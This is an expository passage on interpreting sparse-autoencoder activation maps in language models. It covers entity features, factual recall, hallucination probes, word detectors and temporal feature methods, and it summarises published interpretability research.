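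Kaplan and colleagues also inserted the last token's vector into a prompt with instructions to repeat a word. With vectors from the best layers, the model wrote out the original multi-token word in 64% of cases. It succeeded from at least one layer for 77.4% of the words. For the other 22.6%, either the model hadn't merged the tokens or this method couldn't detect that it had.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found a related effect in names. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover nearby tokens from a vector. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the early layers, both for the current token and for the ones before it. This did not happen at "Star". The researchers interpret the drop as a sign that the model overwrites the separate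 words as it forms a representation of *Star Wars*.

This is indirect evidence, because a probe can fail for other reasons. Feucht and colleagues also used the effect to search Wikipedia text for merged units. In Llama 2 7B, 44.9% of the sequences they recovered were multi-token words or named entities, but in Llama 3 8B only 5% were. Some of the other sequences, such as "gold medalists", may be real units too, but no reference list exists to check them against.

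Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, provide more direct evidence of how the merging works. They split words that are normally one token into two. Llama 2 7B reconstructed some of these well, such as "po" + "or", and others badly, such as "err" + "or". They then copied the attention output at "or" in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from the successful run into the failed one, a technique called activation patching. The failed run moved towards "poor", even though its input still spelled "error". Across 6,409 such pairs, the copy closed 53% of the gap to a successful reconstruction.

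They also tested pairs with the same first token, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier token, and the MLP combines it with the last one. Busigin and Pinter found this pattern in twelve models from eight families. The process took one to five layers in models with one common position encoding and five to ten in models with another. A map from a very early layer may therefore lack a peak at "Reserve" because the model hasn't yet combined the name's tokens.

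"Federal Reserve" consists of two ordinary words, so it is closer to the compounds that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They chose 21 compounds, including "social security", and searched for neurons that fire on the complete phrase but not when either word is paired with a different one. They found many neurons that separated these cases almost perfectly. But in a wider corpus, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases, such as "International Coven" for a neuron that responded to "prime factors".

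For "social security", the summed activations of three such neurons distinguished the phrase from nearly everything else the team observed. This suggests the model represents the phrase with a combination of neurons, which a sparse autoencoder could in principle recover as one feature. A map of any one of the three neurons would also peak on "security", but it would be a mistake to label that neuron "social security".

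Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a special input vector that prompts a model to write out a name from its last token's vector. Without the original text, the best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. With the text available, one of them, Phi-2, improved from 64% to 93%. The last token's vector therefore often lacks the name's full spelling, but the model can get the rest from the original text.

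Morand and colleagues ran the same test on random three-token sequences, and exact matches fell to 9% without the text and at most 19% with it. So the models seem to process names differently from arbitrary strings. The 65% is also a strict score, because "New York City" counts as wrong if the text had "NYC", even though the model could still have plenty of information about the city.

### What the last token contributes to an answer

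In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) measured that kind of information in GPT-2 and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". At each layer, they found the 50 vocabulary tokens that best matched the vector at the subject's last token. They then counted how many of these appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, excluding common words.

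The share rose to nearly 50% in the middle and upper layers. It was much lower at the subject's first token, the token after the subject and the end of the prompt. For "Iron Man", the best matches included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". This conversion gives only an approximate picture of a vector, especially in early layers, but the same measure gave much lower shares for the tokens' initial vectors.

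Most of the added information came from MLPs. When Geva and colleagues switched off ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject's last token in GPT-2, the share of related words fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. The model's long-term knowledge of the Federal Reserve is in its weights, which are the same at every position. The vector at "Reserve" holds information retrieved for this particular text, so "stores" is a misleading word for what happens there.

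To find out whether the model uses that information, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran each prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL read a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers saved all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, which made "Seattle" less likely.
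3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one clean vector, at one position and layer.

The benefit of restoring a vector *h* is the difference in the probability of the correct answer:

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored } h}(\text{answer}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{answer})$$

The noise lowered this probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. When the researchers restored components separately at that token, the MLP contribution peaked at 6.6 points and the attention contribution at 1.6.

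The last token is not the only source, however. In GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found that attention at the end of the prompt directly picked out the predicted answer for 68.2% of prompts. When they blocked it from drawing on the subject's last token, the figure fell to 37.7%. When they allowed it to draw only on that token and the end of the prompt, the figure was 44.4%. The last token was therefore the most important part of the name, but attention still picked out the answer for some prompts without it.

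Meng and colleagues later rewrote facts by editing the MLP weights that operate at this point, and 99.8% of their edits succeeded on a standard test. Their success shows that these weights can control an answer, but not that the facts were stored there. As Geva and colleagues note, Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that editing weights elsewhere can also change a fact.

A peak's effect on the model's answer also depends on the layer. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) uses pairs of prompts with the same question about different entities, and copies vectors from one prompt to the other. Copying the vector at the entity's token transferred the entity's identity in 90–100% of cases in early and middle layers, but only 2–4% in late layers. For the vector at the end of the prompt, the rate rose from about 2% to 88–97%. So by the late layers, the information needed for the answer has already moved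 to the end of the prompt. A late-layer map could still have a strong peak at "Reserve", but the peak might have little effect on the answer.

The prefix rule may not fully explain why models combine a name's tokens at the last one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the noise-and-restore experiment on four models that fill in masked tokens and can use text on both sides. The prefix rule doesn't apply to these models, because a name's first token can draw on its last. The paper still finds the same important site at the subject's last token, in the early to middle layers and mainly in the MLPs.

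### Features for known and unknown entities

The studies above examined whole vectors or neurons, so they don't show whether a single learned feature can track an entity. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features that track whether a model recognises a name at all, which is more general than tracking a particular entity.

They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers left out everything in between. For each feature, they computed how often it fired on the last token of known and unknown names, and took the difference:

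$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that fires on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity, to find ones that weren't specific to a single type, such as athletes. They also removed any feature that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers, and scores in the 2B model levelled off around layer 9.

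The known-entity feature fires on "Michael Jordan", and the unknown-entity feature fires on "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguish the film title *12 Angry Men* from "20 Angry Men", and the Beatles song title "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine". Both song titles end in "Submarine", so a feature that distinguishes them at that word must use the earlier text. This is good evidence that a feature on a name's last token can respond to the whole name.

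But these scores can't show that the last token is special, because Ferrando and colleagues computed them only on that token, which they had chosen in advance based on earlier work. A feature could get a perfect score and also fire on every other token of the name.

The team then raised or lowered the features while the model ran, a method called steering. The features came from the base model, but the tests used the chat version, which sometimes refuses to answer questions about unknown entities. The results come from asking the 2B model 100 such questions.

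| Intervention | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| Raise the unknown-entity feature | Rise to almost 100% |
| Raise the known-entity feature | Fall slightly |
| Stop the model from writing along the unknown-entity direction | Fall substantially |

The model normally refused to answer a question about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, but steering it by raising the known-entity feature made it invent an answer. Raising the unknown-entity feature made it refuse a question about a famous player.

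Part of the mechanism seems to be the retrieval step that Geva and colleagues studied, in which certain attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) move facts from the name to the end of the prompt. These heads draw more on the name's last token when the entity is known. Raising the unknown-entity feature makes them draw less on that token, even for a known entity.

These interventions were very strong. The researchers added a vector about twice the length of the model's normal one, both to the name and to the tokens that end the user's message. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control refusals, but not that an ordinary peak on the last token usually decides them. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

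Later work separates recognising a name from knowing the answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tests a family of Polish models, measuring how spread out their activations are instead of using a learned feature. The measure distinguished famous from obscure athletes with a score of 0.971 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All these athletes were real, so the result doesn't depend on invented names looking odd. Even the smallest model made the distinction, but larger models answered more accurately. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) calls this evidence purely correlational because it doesn't show whether the models use the signal.

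Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict whether an answer will be right. The best one in an earlier Gemma chat model scored 0.732 on the same scale. They measured it on a token just before the answer begins, after the model had read the whole question. A known-entity peak on a name is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will answer a question correctly.

### Detecting invented names token by token

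In those experiments, the user supplies the name. When a model invents one in a long answer, a detector has to work while the model is writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a probe that gives every token a probability of belonging to an invented entity:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

Here $h_i$ is the model's vector at token *i*, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. This is the same calculation as an encoder's, with σ in place of ReLU, so the output is also a token-level map. The main difference is that the researchers chose the concept first and trained the direction on labelled examples. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, produced the labels by searching the web to check the names, dates and citations in long answers.

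On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe scored 0.87 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Allowing small changes to the language model raised this to 0.90. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers and takes more computation, scored 0.71. But the labels were imperfect. A human annotator agreed with them in 84% of 50 cases, and in a test with planted errors, the labelling process caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

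A probe need not peak on an entity's last token. The error may lie in only part of an entity, such as the "02" in "born in 2002". Obeso and colleagues therefore gradually changed the training objective until one high score anywhere in an invented entity was enough, and at test time they used the highest score within each entity. This let the probe peak wherever the evidence was strongest, subject to the prefix rule. If the first token of an invented name could also begin a real one, the probe can detect at most a risk at that token that the name is invented.

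*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network and reports better detection. A nonlinear probe still gives one number per token, but its map is harder to compare with a learned feature's because the probe no longer corresponds to a single direction in the model's vectors.

### Short names, aliases and pronouns

The last-token rule is approximate. An entity feature can become strong once the text makes the entity identifiable, which often happens at the end of the name but can happen earlier. Feucht and colleagues point out that a model that has read "The", "E" and "iff" may already represent the Eiffel Tower before it reaches "el" and "Tower". For a one-token name such as "France", the first and last tokens are the same.

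"The Fed" is a short alias for the Federal Reserve, and its meaning also depends on the words before it. In a sentence that begins "Fed up with high rates, borrowers protested", the model processes "Fed" before the words that rule out the central bank. In "The Fed", the article already makes the central bank much more likely.

A feature labeled "Federal Reserve" may respond to the full name, the alias "Fed" or both. Neuronpedia has one for GPT-2 small with the label "references to interest rates and the actions of the Federal Reserve". The output tokens it promotes include "Fed", "anke" and "ellen". The last two are presumably the endings of Bernanke and Yellen, two former chairs. Neuronpedia's page for a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B lists three versions of "Fed" among the promoted tokens.

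These lists show which words each feature makes more likely, not which words it fires on. To test the alias directly, a reader could enter the example sentence with "The Fed" in place of "The Federal Reserve". If the feature represents the institution, it should fire at "Fed" about as strongly as it did at "Reserve", and stay at or near zero at "fed" in "She fed the cat". If it fires only at "Reserve", it may be a feature for the phrase "The Federal Reserve".

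A description like "the central bank" doesn't name a particular institution. A general central-bank feature can fire at "bank" from the phrase alone, but a Federal Reserve feature needs earlier context. One way to test for this difference is to compare "The Fed met on Tuesday. The central bank raised rates" with the same text using "ECB" instead of "Fed". A general feature should respond similarly at "bank" in both texts, and a Federal Reserve feature should respond more strongly in the first.

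**Pronouns.** In "The Federal Reserve raised rates because it feared inflation", attention can bring information about the institution to "it". In "Before it raised rates, the Federal Reserve consulted economists", the pronoun comes before the name, so the vector at "it" can't identify the institution, though a human reader easily connects the two. No activation at a pronoun may therefore mean only that the name hasn't appeared yet.

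A study of "I" and "you" shows that the features active on a pronoun can depend on whom it refers to. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *"Many Are My Names"*, gave a Gemma 3 chat model emotional messages, either in its normal assistant role or after telling it to play a character, such as a janitor or a dog. They kept only features whose firing rates differed between settings and that had a consistent effect when steered. At the three layers they examined, 7, 19 and 8 of these features were most active on the word "you" in the user's message. The word was the same in every setting, so the differences must come from earlier text. The study covers only the participants in a conversation, so "it" in a news report may work differently.

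### Two institutions in one sentence

If a sentence mentions two institutions, the model has to keep track of which facts belong to which. This is called binding. Consider these two sentences:

- "The Federal Reserve raised rates and the Bank of Japan cut them."
- "The Federal Reserve cut rates and the Bank of Japan raised them."

The peaks for three features might look like this, with invented values:

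| Feature | Peak in the first sentence | Peak in the second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Reserve, 8.0 | Reserve, 8.0 |
| Bank of Japan | Japan, 7.5 | Japan, 7.4 |
| Rate increase | raised, 6.0 | raised, 6.1 |

The two sets of peaks are nearly identical, although the sentences have opposite meanings. "Raised" is closer to "Reserve" in the first sentence, but a reader learns this from the word order, not from the activations.

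Under the prefix rule, the activation at "Reserve" is exactly the same in both sentences, because "raised" and "cut" come later. The vector there can contain general knowledge about the Federal Reserve, but nothing from the rest of the sentence. The model has to represent that information at later tokens or compute it when needed by attending to earlier ones. So even if all four premises hold, the activation at the last token of a name contains only part of what the model represents about an entity in a text.

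*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) includes a prompt format that tests binding. The prompt states the capital of A, then the capital of B, and ends with "The capital of A is". The correct continuation is A's capital, even though B's appeared more recently. With real countries, the model could answer from general knowledge, so invented pairings would test binding better.

The same format could show where binding appears in a map. A researcher would swap only the two cities and compare the activations at the second mention of A. Only the order of the preceding words would differ, so a feature that changed there would be sensitive to which city came with which country, or at least to the order of the cities. No feature could change at the first mention of A, because neither city has appeared yet. Danilov and colleagues cite Feng and Steinhardt (2023) as evidence that transformers bind information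 about entities to context-dependent representations. A feature that fires only on the entity's name would not reveal this binding.

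## Concepts: word detectors, topic features and punctuation

The obvious place for a name feature to peak is the end of the name. The concept "monetary policy" has no such obvious place in the example sentence, and a feature for it could reasonably fire on "rates", on "inflation" or on almost every token. Concept features therefore produce maps of quite different shapes, and the shape is a first clue to what a feature responds to.

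### Three shapes of map

- A **word detector** fires on one token, such as "rates", in any context.
- A **word-in-context feature** fires on one token in some contexts only, for example on "rates" after "interest" but not after "hotel".
- A **topic feature** fires on many tokens of a passage about its subject, including words like "to" that have nothing to do with the subject by themselves.

A simple measure of shape is the peak's share of the feature's total activation in the text:

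$$C = \frac{\max_t a_t}{\sum_t a_t}$$

For the three features in the invented map, it gives these values:

| Feature | Peak | Total | Peak's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 8.0 | 10.1 | 0.79 |
| Interest rates | 7.0 | 11.0 | 0.64 |
| Monetary policy | 6.5 | 37.0 | 0.18 |

A feature that is active on only one token has a share of 1, and one that is equally active on all ten tokens has a share of 0.1. The monetary-policy feature's share is close to the lower end, as expected for a topic feature.

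Shares are comparable only within the same text. A topic feature with a steady activation of 5 has a share of 0.1 over ten tokens and 0.01 over a hundred. Repetition also lowers the share. If "rates" occurs twice, the share of a perfect detector for the word drops from 1 to 0.5, although the detector's behaviour hasn't changed.

The share also can't separate a word detector from a word-in-context feature, since both have one sharp peak in the example sentence. That takes a second sentence with the same word in a different sense, as in these invented values:

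| Kind of feature | "rates" in the example sentence | "to" in the example sentence | "rates" in "The hotel raised its rates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word detector | 7.0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Word-in-context feature | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Topic feature | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Real features often fall between these kinds. The invented interest-rate feature peaks at "rates" but also has an activation of 2.5 at "interest", so it's not a pure detector for either word.

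### Published features about rates and central banks

Neuronpedia has features on this subject for several models, probably of more than one kind. One layer 0 feature in GPT-2 promotes the output token "rates". At that layer, a token's vector contains little information beyond the token itself, so the feature is most likely a word detector. The word it detects may not be "rates", though, because a feature that promotes "rates" might well fire on "interest".

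A Gemma 3 feature is labelled "Federal Reserve interest rate hikes", which combines an institution, a quantity and a direction. The GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 9B features described earlier have broader labels, which mention both interest rates and the Federal Reserve's actions.

Anyone can check the narrow label in the feature's test box. If the label is right, the feature should be strong at "rates" in "The Federal Reserve raised interest rates", because the model has all three parts by that word. It should be much weaker at "rates" in "The Federal Reserve cut interest rates". If the two values are about equal, the label is too specific, and the feature responds to the Federal Reserve's rate decisions in general or just to "interest rates".

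Densities from different dictionaries are not comparable as measures of how specific a feature is. The average density in a dictionary is the number of features active per token divided by the total number of features. In the Gemma 2 9B dictionary, that is 113 out of 16,384, or 0.69%, so the Federal Reserve feature's density of 0.2% is well below average. In a Gemma 3 dictionary with about 262,000 features and 60 active at a time, the average would be 0.02%, so a feature with a density of 0.2% would fire unusually often. Density also depends on the corpus, since any central-bank feature fires more often on financial news than on recipes.

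### How many features follow single words?

Word detectors seem to be very common, at least in older dictionaries. *Tokenized SAEs* estimates that 35–45% of the features in a popular set of GPT-2 dictionaries mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. One test ran single tokens through the model, preceded only by the start marker, and 76% of the features at layer 8 fired for at least one of them. A minority of features didn't respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these looked more interesting semantically.

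The paper attributes this to unbalanced training data. Some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others in web text, and the autoencoder's loss is averaged over tokens, so devoting a feature to a frequent sequence reduces the loss a lot. Adding features doesn't solve the problem. In larger dictionaries, each feature responded to a smaller set of tokens.

The proposed remedy is to give the decoder a separate vector $u$ for each token in the vocabulary:

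$$\hat{x}_t = b_{\text{dec}} + u_{\text{token}(t)} + \sum_i f_i(x_t)\, d_i$$

The lookup table supplies the part of the vector that depends only on the current token, and the features represent the rest. The encoder doesn't change, so the procedure for computing a map stays the same. Fewer than 5% of the features in the new dictionaries responded strongly to any single token presented alone, and the new dictionaries reconstructed vectors as well as the old ones with about 25% fewer active features. In a blind rating from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics), the average for a Top-k dictionary rose from 1.7 to 3.0, but this is weak evidence because the rating covered only 20 features per dictionary.

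A feature can also follow single words even when its label describes something abstract. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested supposed reasoning features. For each of 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they selected the 100 features whose maximum activations differed most between ordinary web text and step-by-step answers, including worked solutions.

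For each feature, they then found the 30 tokens with the highest mean activation and computed their share of the feature's total activation across the corpus. Those 30 tokens accounted for more than half of the total in 30–78% of the selected features, depending on the combination. This share measures concentration over the vocabulary, which can differ from concentration within a text. For example, a feature for the end of any bank's name would have a high peak share in each sentence but could peak on hundreds of different words.

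High concentration is only a correlation, so Ma and colleagues also ran an injection test. They took ordinary passages of 64 tokens, inserted a few of a feature's favourite tokens, typically three, and measured the change in activation:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean with insertion} - \text{mean without}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

Between 45% and 90% of the features rose by at least 0.2, which counts as a small effect. The researchers tried several ways of inserting tokens and kept the strongest result for each feature, which makes small effects easier to find. This selection is less likely to explain the large effects, of 0.8 or more, that 23–66% of the features showed. In two older Gemma 2 models, only 1–8% of the features showed large effects, so the extent of the problem depends heavily on the model and dictionary.

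Ma and colleagues asked a language model to write counterexamples for the features that didn't respond to inserted tokens. These were ordinary texts meant to activate the feature and paraphrased reasoning meant not to. In the main experiments they tested 248 such features, and none tracked reasoning reliably by their criteria. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down". The features were selected for one abstract behaviour, so the results don't show what share of a whole dictionary is word detectors.

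Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the pattern. Suppose that a vector contains a cue, such as the word "wait", with strength 3 along one direction. The reasoning also has strength 3, but it is spread randomly over 100 directions because the same step can take so many forms. Each of these directions then has a typical strength of only 0.3. With a penalty of λ = 1 on total activation, the best sparse code lowers every strength by 0.5 and sets anything smaller to zero. It keeps 69% of the cue's squared length but only about 3% of the reasoning's. (The numbers are invented, but the calculation follows the paper's model.)

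The calculation assumes that the dictionary contains all the right directions, so a better dictionary wouldn't help. It leaves out how real dictionaries learn, and the researchers present it as motivation for their tests. It also suggests that "monetary policy" is a more favourable case than "reasoning", since texts about monetary policy share a subject and much of their vocabulary.

### Why topic features flicker

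According to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), features for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions, so a topic feature may not stay on for as long as the topic lasts. In a map of a paragraph about the Federal Reserve, a dark token could be followed by three blank ones, a faint one and another dark one, with no obvious change of subject.

Competition under Top-k selection can produce such gaps even if the model's vectors barely change, as in this invented case where the dictionary keeps two features at each position:

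| Feature | Strength at first token | Shown | Strength at next token | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary policy | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Business news | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Government bodies | 2.8 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

No strength changes by more than 0.2, but the monetary-policy feature disappears from the map and another takes its place.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that the fault lies in an assumption behind standard sparse autoencoders. The sparsity penalty is a sum over positions. In Bayesian terms, minimising such a sum is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that the activations at different positions are independent:

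$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ stands for all the feature activations at position *t*. Under this assumption, a monetary-policy feature that is active at "rates" is no more likely than usual to be active at the next token. The assumption also implies that every position needs about the same number of features, however much text comes before it.

Neither assumption fits real models well. Lubana and colleagues projected a token's vector onto the vectors of the preceding 500 tokens, which explained up to 80% of its variance. A measure that approximates how many concepts are needed to explain the vectors also increased later in a text.

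This criticism is more defensible as a claim about standard training, which doesn't favor a steady feature over several intermittent ones that reconstruct the vectors equally well. The assumption doesn't force activations to be independent, because the encoder reads real vectors, and similar vectors can activate the same feature on many tokens in a row. Researchers have tried several ways to make training favor steady features.

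**Predicting part of each vector.** Lubana and colleagues' own method, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each vector into a part predictable from earlier positions and a new part:

$$\hat{x}_t = D\,(z_t^{\text{pred}} + z_t^{\text{new}})$$

The columns of *D* are the feature directions. An attention layer computes the predictable activations from the preceding vectors, and a standard sparse autoencoder handles the remainder, which is the only part with a sparsity constraint. Reconstruction error on Gemma 2 2B was about the same as for good standard dictionaries. On web text it was 0.139 for both, and on code it was 0.152, compared with 0.149 for the standard dictionaries.

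In 50 synthetic stories with clear event boundaries, the predictable activations were much more alike within an event than across events. Standard activations mostly grouped tokens by word. The predictable activations also gave the right structure for sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be the verb.

The additional attention module is large, at about a billion parameters according to *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026). The predictable activations are also dense, so a map of them is harder to read because it has no clean division between tokens where a feature fires and tokens where it doesn't. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that they still assume independence, but now only for the new part.

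**Training neighbouring tokens to agree.** Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the ordinary encoder and change the loss. They designate 20% of the features as high-level and the rest as low-level. The high-level features must rebuild the vector as well as they can by themselves, and the low-level ones then help with what is left. A third term compares the high-level activations $z_t$ with those at the previous token:

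$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{e^{s(z_t,\; z_{t-1})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t,\; z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}$$

The function *s* is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over every text *j* in the training batch, including the current one. (The full loss also makes the comparison in the other direction.) In a batch of two texts, the loss is 0.40 if the similarity is 0.9 to the previous token in the same text and 0.2 to the previous token in the other text. If the high-level features were identical everywhere, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69. The comparison with other texts therefore keeps the model from making the features smooth by giving them the same value everywhere.

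Bhalla and colleagues tested the result on a text spliced from a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The strongest features changed clearly at most of the joins and were fairly steady between them. Simple classifiers identified a text's subject more accurately from the new features than from standard ones, and did only slightly worse on grammar. Compared with the best standard dictionaries, the fraction of variance explained fell from 0.95 to 0.94 in one model and from 0.76 to 0.75 in the other.

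Across the whole dictionary, however, the features were barely smoother than before. Bhalla and colleagues measured each feature's largest change between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's vector, so a lower score means a smoother feature. On Gemma 2 2B, the full dictionary scored 0.13, the same as one of the standard dictionaries. The high-level features scored 0.10 and the low-level ones 0.15. The new loss seems mainly to have sorted the smoother behaviour into the high-level features and the jumpier behaviour into the low-level ones.

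**Giving each feature a memory.** Luo and colleagues let the dictionary learn how long each feature should last. The encoder computes an ordinary activation $a_t$, and the feature's displayed state $h_t$ combines it with the previous state:

$$h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda)\, a_t$$

Here λ is a memory rate, unrelated to the sparsity penalty above. If λ is 0.8, a single activation of 5.0 produces a state of 1.0, which decays to 0.8, then 0.64, and halves in about three tokens. If λ is 0.99, halving takes 69 tokens. Training sets λ separately for each feature, according to whether carrying the state forward helps rebuild later vectors.

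Most features learned short memories. The slowest 1% contained most of the information about the current subject, and selecting features by λ alone worked nearly as well as selecting them with subject labels. In another test, Gemma 2 2B processed transcripts of AI agents that had encountered malicious instructions in emails or web pages. Fast features and standard dictionaries detected the instructions best where they appeared. Up to 350 tokens later, the slow features still detected them better than the others, whose performance fell toward chance.

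The method reconstructed about as well as the standard dictionaries and adds only one number per feature. The slow features were harder to explain from short excerpts, with a label score of 0.79 on Gemma, compared with 0.89 for the fast features.

**Encoding longer passages.** *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids flicker by averaging the model's vectors over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and encoding that average, $\mu_A$, instead of single tokens. One version reconstructs $\mu_A$, with loss $\lVert \mu_A - \hat{y}(\mu_A) \rVert^2$. Another predicts the average of the neighbouring chunk, $\mu_B$, with loss $\lVert \mu_B - \hat{y}(\mu_A) \rVert^2$, so features that capture only the wording of the first chunk are of little use. A third combines both targets. All three include a small term that revives unused features.

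In dictionaries for Qwen3.5-9B, 34.8% of a random sample of features from the first version passed a test for stable high-level concepts, compared with 17.2% for a standard dictionary. The test required that at least six of ten texts share a meaning and that no fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could explain the activations. After the researchers removed verbal cues such as "wait", the first version still detected 66% of the cases in which a solution changed course, while the token-level dictionaries detected under 5%.

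Training on chunks lowers the resolution of activation maps. The smallest training chunk is more than three times as long as the example sentence, so a chunk-level feature might show that a paragraph is about monetary policy but not whether "rates" or "inflation" contributed more.

### Is the smoothness in the model?

The best evidence that some smoothness comes from the model is a control experiment by Luo and colleagues on standard dictionaries, which they trained without any preference for smooth features. After a feature fired, the model's later vectors stayed more aligned than usual with the feature's direction. This alignment faded faster in shuffled texts, which joined coherent sentences from different documents so that the subject kept changing. Earlier activations also helped to rebuild later vectors in natural documents, but activations from shuffled documents did not.

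A concept can persist in the model's vectors even when the map shows its feature on only some tokens, because a blank token may still have a value just below the threshold.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried comparing each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour. This made the high-level features much better at identifying which passage a token came from, but worse at identifying its part of speech. The model was the same, so the difference came from the training objective.

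The smoothness of a designated group may not even be reproducible. Luo and colleagues trained their own temporal autoencoders on the same two models and measured smoothness in the same way:

| Temporal autoencoder | Model | High-level features | Low-level features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Luo and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 0.10 | 0.15 |
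| Luo and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The Gemma results agree exactly, but on Pythia the supposedly smooth features are the jumpier ones. Luo and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, so a less favourable training setup may explain the reversal. Their own slow features score 0.03 on Gemma, but that score is measured on the state $h_t$, a running average with a long memory, which is bound to be smooth whatever the model is doing.

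When reading a map, it matters most whether the dictionary has its own memory. A temporal autoencoder uses context only during training and then encodes each vector separately. If a biology feature stays active after the text has moved on to Darwin's letter, something in the later vectors must be activating it. Bhalla and colleagues saw some of this leakage and suggest that the model retains past context. With a persistent autoencoder, the same leakage could come from the dictionary's old state fading. Showing $a_t$ next to $h_t$ would separate the two cases, because $h_t$ can be active without a response to the current vector but $a_t$ can't.

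### Concepts at full stops, commas and newlines

In the invented map, the monetary-policy feature has an activation of 5.0 at the full stop, higher than at "Reserve" or "raised". The full stop's vector can draw on the whole sentence, and the token itself has little meaning that would compete for space in the vector, so a high activation there need not be an error.

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges and colleagues reported that a single direction captures much of how models represent positive and negative feeling. The direction was active on emotional words and also on names and punctuation after those words, a pattern they called the summarization motif.

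They then tested whether the model used the information at those places. On a film review classification task, removing the sentiment direction at every token reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 76%, and removing it only at commas reduced it by 36%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have gathered that information from the preceding words and used it later. This drop in accuracy is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information at commas than high activation on a comma in a map.

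Later studies suggest that the pattern extends beyond sentiment. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev et al., 2025) reported that punctuation, articles and other seemingly minor tokens carry a surprising amount of context, and that removing them from the input made models worse at answering questions. Luo and colleagues found that their fast features fired more often than expected on nouns, while the slow ones favoured punctuation and conjunctions. Since the slow features are also the ones that track the topic, the model may refresh much of its information about the topic at a comma or an "and".

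One plausible reason is that the model is trained to predict the next token. The word after "interest" is quite predictable from the last few words, so knowing the general subject adds little. But almost any word could follow a full stop, so the subject helps much more there, and training would encourage the model to make it available at that point.

In chat models, the same reasoning applies to the tokens between the user's message and the reply. According to Danilov and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues showed in 2026 that the position just before the reply predicts the reply's emotion. In Gemma's chat format, that position holds a newline. A map of only the reply's words would miss this signal.

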